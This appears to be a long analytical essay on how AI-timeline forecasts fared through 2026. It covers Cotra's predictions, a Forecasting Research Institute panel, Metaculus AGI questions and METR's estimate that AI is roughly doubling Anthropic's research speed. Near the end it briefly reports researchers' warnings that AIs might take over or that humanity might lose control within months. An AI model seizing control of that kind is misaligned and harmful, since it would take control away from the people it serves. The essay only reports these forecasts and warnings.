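Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the survey. She registered her answers a week before the o3 announcement and scored them a year later on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She predicted about $17 billion in revenue, little more than half the true figure. She pointed out that these errors were the opposite of what is usually believed, which is that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate practical use.

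In January 2026 she made ten predictions about tasks that AI might do by the end of the year. She put the chance at about 80% for each of five easier tasks, such as organising a child's birthday party, and about 20% for each of five harder ones, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that AI would outperform the top human expert in every field.

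Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores the ten tasks as of 13 August. Several AI systems had got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Anthropic's Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. Nobody had shown an AI organising the wedding, and the result was unclear even for the birthday party. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

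She did not think this meant she had to raise the probabilities of the extreme outcomes. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. People whose views she respected had also told her in January that her predictions were probably too bullish. The first reason is stronger. Benchmark sceptics make the same argument, but she makes it while taking short timelines seriously.

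If an event hasn't happened yet, the probability that it will happen by a fixed deadline falls as the deadline approaches, even without news, so a forecaster who keeps that probability unchanged is not quite ignoring the news. If the chance of near-full automation had been spread evenly over the year, her 10% in January would have shrunk to about 4% by mid-August. A forecaster who still said 10% would have more than doubled the estimated monthly chance.

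Scoring before the deadline also biases the results towards finding that forecasts underestimated progress. In August, AI can already have beaten a forecast for December, but it can't yet have fallen short of one. Unlike a simple count of beaten forecasts, Cotra's estimate of the pace is partly protected from this bias because she also judged which tasks were merely on track.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

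Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public about AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

Under the institute's demanding definition, an AGI system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

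The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047. These median years are earlier than they would be without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. For the experts, multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. That date is rough because the medians of separate answers may not be consistent with each other.

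The wording may push the date even later, because a company could have the system for some time before selling it, and a sceptical panel could take years to agree on what it was seeing. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the panel's survey on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter there noted that researchers often ask such "third-person" questions to get more truthful answers, though this does not settle whether the institute worded its question well.

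The published results include no earlier answers to the AGI question, so they can't show whether the 2050 forecast had moved. The institute did repeat a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on that scale, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

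By then the panel already had reason to think its short-run forecasts were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey wave from late 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

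That score came from a test with only 15 problems, as a commenter under the report noted. Earlier models had together solved three of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Going from three to five is much less dramatic than compressing five years of predicted progress into a few weeks, although the experts knew what they were forecasting.

The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon are harder to excuse. The best value was 1.5 hours when the spring wave opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said it would do so in 2030. Either the experts expected growth to slow abruptly in 2027, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the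 survey closed.

Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, found the same pattern more widely in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's October scoring has the same problem as any early scoring of year-end forecasts, though a forecast that progress has already exceeded is wrong whatever happens next. He also noted that most forecasters, himself included, had been right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment yet.

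Todd attributes his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. This was reasonable given what he knew, but the faster trend continued, and his forecasts were too low on several indicators at once because they all depended on the same uncertain trend.

Some groups have changed their forecasts a lot after a surprise. In 2022, AI researchers in a large survey expected AI to become able to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, they said 2025, which was probably still too late, since AI could arguably do it already. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the same two surveys.

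### Metaculus and the date that slipped

Anyone can make predictions on the forecasting platform Metaculus and change them at any time. Its median forecast for the arrival of "weakly general" AI moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 about two years later, and to January 2026 by 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. January 2026 passed without Metaculus declaring that the AI had arrived.

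In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. Over the next 11 months it moved later, to August 2028, while benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rose quickly. Metaculus' harder question, about "general" AI, also requires robotic skills.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Gap |
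|---|---|---|---|
| Late August 2025 | April 2027 | – | – |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| Late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.2 years |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus date for the weaker kind of general AI moved ten months later, while the date for general AI moved eight months earlier. Growing pessimism about AI in general can't explain why the two dates moved in opposite directions, though it fits 2025 fairly well. The median for general AI was April 2030 in early 2025, according to an older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and had moved more than three years later by October. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks published forecasts, also found that Metaculus and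 several well-known individuals moved later during 2025. But every individual in its comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

The weaker question has unusual conditions. As set out in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the question, a single system has to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that pass as human in conversation
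- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading
- score as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

Systems that get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad should have no trouble with the mathematics in a school exam. But a developer that trains on much of the internet may be unable to show that its model saw fewer than ten such exams in training, and no company gains much by arranging the Turing test. However capable AI becomes, the question can stay open because nobody has run the tests. A forecaster who noticed this in 2026 had good reason to choose a later date without lowering their estimate of the models' abilities.

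The median forecast on an open question also moves later as time passes without the event. In August 2025, the middle half of the forecast ran from January 2026 to June 2030. Straight lines between the published quartiles put about 36% of the probability before late July 2026. Removing that 36% moves the median to mid-2029, nearly a year later than the actual median in July 2026. Straight lines exaggerate the shift somewhat, since the probability is probably densest soon after the old median, but the passing of time could still account for all 16 months of the actual shift. On this calculation, whatever else the forecasters learned that year moved the median earlier.

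The calculation also assumes that all forecasters remove dates that have passed, but some do not. In late October 2026, the lower quartile on Metaculus for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a month in the past. Some forecasters must have believed that an existing system would qualify, or had not updated their forecasts. Either would make the median move later by less than the calculation suggests.

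New participants explain less of the change. The question had 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,800 in July 2026. If everyone counted equally, the median would have moved by only about six months even if every newcomer had put all their probability after August 2028. Newcomers could have had more influence if Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight. The totals also don't show how many earlier participants revised their forecasts.

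By late October 2026 the slip had reversed. The date for weakly general AI had moved almost a year earlier in three months and was slightly earlier than the median a year before on the question that the user Anthony posed in 2020. The date for general AI had moved nearly two years earlier. The passage of time alone would have pushed both dates later, and the number of forecasters had hardly changed. Existing forecasters evidently changed their minds, either about AI or about whether a system would meet the conditions.

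The platform's forecasts on different questions still don't fit together well. On a third question, about the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence, the median in October was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the crowd's date for general AI. Adding medians is not strictly valid, and only 357 people had answered the third question. But anyone who quotes one of these dates as the crowd's view of AGI is also choosing a definition of AGI.

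## November 2026: the forecasts return to 2027

By late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters had already moved their dates earlier. On 5 November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, as in its scenario.

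### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for computing power and headcount, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to AI models.

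METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project accepted the estimate but disagreed about parts of the evidence. METR explained that a marked acceleration would have been surprising beforehand. Improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, so an acceleration would have required something else to grow a great deal.

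Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

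Zvi took METR to be implying that the hidden evidence strengthens the case. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the public version favours an explanation other than AI, and Anthropic also removed the name of that explanation.

### How much faster

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

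| Calculation | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval belongs to METR's main method. Changing the method widens the range, and at its lower end almost no acceleration is left.

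The 1.7 comes from Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because, as Infobae reported, it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. A commenter had warned Greenblatt in 2025 that released models might make progress look slower than it was, and in this case they did. Zvi thought someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no change in its rate before or after.

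METR gave two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast and would be a reason to prefer the lower figure. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make comparisons between companies less reliable but cast little doubt on Anthropic's own trend.

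The public ECI shows no comparable change. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that it was gaining about 15 points a year, and Naam describes its rise as steady. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong reanalysis of METR's graph, uses a recent AECI trend of about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15. If a point represents about the same amount of progress on both indexes, Anthropic went from the industry's usual speed to nearly double it. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. By that rule, the horizon doubles every four months at 15 points a year and about every two months at 29.

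Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with the leading companies, and that kind of growth ends when a company reaches the front. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. But the date of the first SAR depends on the leading company, so an acceleration confined to Anthropic would still bring that date forward if Anthropic is in front.

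dprkay also tested whether a one-off jump would explain the graph better than a steeper trend. The data fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Starting the faster growth ten weeks after an early version of Mythos raised that to 1.69. A jump adds points once, while a steeper trend keeps adding them, so the distinction matters for 2027. Even this sceptical reading leaves a large acceleration, however, and dprkay's own guess was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and about twice by the autumn. With so few models and such wide error bars, dprkay added, the pattern might also be noise that happens to match what people expected.

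### How much of it comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps" about 80% of it. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, but that does not rule out other explanations. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. dprkay noted that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

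Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response of 10 November, that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. METR's two figures are enough to reproduce this. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an extra 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives 1.72. Taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale instead gives 1.67.

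The same calculation with METR's other figures shows how much the result can vary.

| Total acceleration | If AI caused 50% of it | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 times | 1.95 | 2.5 |

Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the estimate that includes all developers is correct, he was about right. The AI Futures Project's figure depends on both METR's main estimate and its guess about AI's share, and METR called that guess very uncertain.

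### Why the model gave it less than 4%

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model was the most aggressive of the three the project published. It gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7.

The main reason is that faster work by staff brings a much smaller gain in overall progress. Under Greenblatt's formula from April, which is simpler than the project's model, AI would have to be as useful as having everyone work about 3.7 times as fast to make AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift in August was 2, and at his expected rate it would have reached about 2.5 by mid-November. Even if that uplift had applied to all staff work, not only coding, the formula would give an overall speed-up of only 1.44.

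According to Lifland and colleagues, a speed-up of 1.7 puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario would therefore reach this level around April 2027, 24 months after publication, but AI actually reached it in 19 months. By the method of the February grading, that is about 1.26 times the scenario's pace. A closely related measure, the speed-up of AI software research, had a pace of only 0.17 for 2025.

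But the speed-up came about differently than in the story, where OpenBrain has had a superhuman coder for a month by April 2027. METR was told that AI at Anthropic was still mainly assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life". A forecaster who thinks the last steps to full automation are the hardest can therefore accept the 1.7 figure and still expect SAR well after 2027.

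### Filtering the model's runs

The project did not have time to build a new model before publishing. It kept the old one, with the same range of settings, and looked only at the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for SAR was February 2027.

This is Bayes' rule applied to simulations, and it can move a forecast a lot. Suppose a model's runs are slow, medium or fast, with these invented numbers.

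| Type of run | Share at first | Chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November | Share after filtering | Share if METR's figure may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 0.1% | 2% | 33% |
| Medium | 30% | 2% | 16% | 33% |
| Fast | 10% | 30% | 82% | 33% |

Of all the runs, 3.7% pass the filter, and most of those are fast. In the last column, the forecaster allows for METR reporting 1.7 when the true value is lower. The chance of such a report is then 5% in a slow run, 10% in a medium one and 30% in a fast one, and the share of fast runs rises only to a third. METR's own range is 1.3 to 3, and even a small chance of measurement error matters a lot when a result is very unlikely under the model.

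Filtering also can't add an explanation that the model lacks. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is in some tension with METR's finding about autonomous work, although a median human researcher may not make highly significant contributions either. If something else caused the speed, such as better use of AI assistants, the surviving runs have the right speed for the wrong reason, and their dates for SAR are probably too early. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

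They tried a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2 times in May 2026. Under it, AI's contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. This is fast, but slower than in most runs that met the first condition, so the date for SAR moved later.

### The simpler extrapolations

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty about its settings |
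| Extend employees' reports of their productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each extra ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |

The straight-line extrapolation of research taste shows most clearly what changed. It assumes that automation will not speed up progress any further, and still reaches SAR in 2027 because the recent rate is so high. The method based on ECI points gives December if the employees' reports are accurate, and July if AI provided no meaningful help a year earlier, because the same speed-up must then have happened in less time. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep accelerating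 progress, which critics of short timelines dispute.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. If the company's recent progress is unusual, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction. Zvi also quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with the research perhaps close to fully automated by the end of the year. This repeats the project's third method, so it adds no separate support.

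In their final forecasts, all of the project's forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development a lot. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, so it moved about three years earlier in a single revision. The new dates are still later than the filtered model's date of February, which is sensible because that result depends heavily on one uncertain number.

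The condition about a slowdown had also become more important after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September. A reader who thinks governments or companies may act on such calls should give SAR in 2027 a lower probability than the project does.

### Doubts about 2027

Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He worried that some people now expected superintelligence in 2027 when it was only a possibility.

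The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more alarmed. In Zvi's summary, he expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. His range is for when a takeover could happen, not a median date for SAR. Lifland, whose median was 2027, similarly warned that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

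Naam objects that measures like the AECI are a poor guide to real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tasks and tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. It would matter even less to a forecast that already allowed for messy tasks, as *AI 2027* did.

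His evidence that OpenAI's real tasks lengthened slowly from June to October counts more against a 2027 date, because it suggests that the gap is widening. It does not directly contradict METR, which studied another company and limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. METR also said it might be overestimating the acceleration, partly because the AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers. Comparable task records from Anthropic would help settle the matter, and Naam called it irresponsible of the company to withhold so much.

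Zvi's other complaint was that anyone who made a large update in November should have made it earlier. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before METR's report, had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In July, Kwa (2026) had calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output, though colleagues at METR disagreed. He based this on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling everyone's speed makes AI progress only about 1.3 times as fast, so a forecaster relying on Kwa's argument alone would not have reached 1.7.

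Anthropic's public statements had also been on the low side. Its August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version with a central estimate just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

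Zvi is right that part of the news was public before November. But forecasters had reason to discount a company's claims about itself, especially when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. They had reason to update further once an outside group had seen the internal data and reached a similar figure. A forecaster who had ignored Anthropic's claims altogether until then had made the mistake Zvi describes.

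### Whether the lengthening of 2025 was a mistake

Most of the evidence that shortened the forecasts did not exist when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt lengthened theirs in the summer of 2025. METR dates the acceleration from October of that year and doubts that AI was the main cause at first. As late as May 2026, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2, by the project's own second condition. So there was probably little AI-driven acceleration to miss in mid-2025, and the horizon had fallen short of the jump Greenblatt thought possible.

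The AI Futures Model of December 2025 looks worse in hindsight. It lowered the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. About half of that reduction came from fixing titotal's bug, which was right regardless of later events. The other half came from a new estimate, which now looks too low if METR's figure is correct. The model also added a year for slower growth in computing power and staff. METR, without much confidence, saw no significant bottleneck in computing power for the next 12 months, and a slowdown after that is still possible.

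The forecast of August 2026 is the hardest to defend, because Anthropic's survey and risk report and Kwa's estimate were all available by the end of that month. An event with a probability just under 4% happens about one time in 25, so one such surprise does not prove that the model was bad. But if the 1.7 is right, it would count heavily against the model, because a forecaster who had given the same event 30% would beat it by a likelihood ratio of at least 7.5.

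Greenblatt had stated in advance what would change his mind. Under his formula, a 1.7x speed-up implies a 3.7-fold gain in staff speed, which is close to the fourfold gain he had called very unlikely in his April post for Redwood Research. If he accepts METR's figure, a large revision would follow from his earlier reasoning rather than from the mood in November.

The test for excess belief movement can't show that the AI Futures Project overreacted, because the test needs probabilities and the project's announcement gives mostly medians and the word "likely". The exception is Kokotajlo's 50% probability of SAR before 2029. Even a revision from 50% to 100% would produce a movement of 0.25, which equals the initial uncertainty, so no single revision from 50% can fail the test.

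The milestone itself hasn't arrived either. The forecasts returned to 2027, but the dates forecast in 2025 may still turn out to be closer. Greenblatt's first revision can eventually be scored, because he gave probabilities for a fixed date. He cut his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. On the Brier scale from 0 to 2, where a yes-or-no forecast scores twice its squared error, that change will have worsened his score by 0.32 if the automation arrives in time and improved it by 0.08 if it doesn't.
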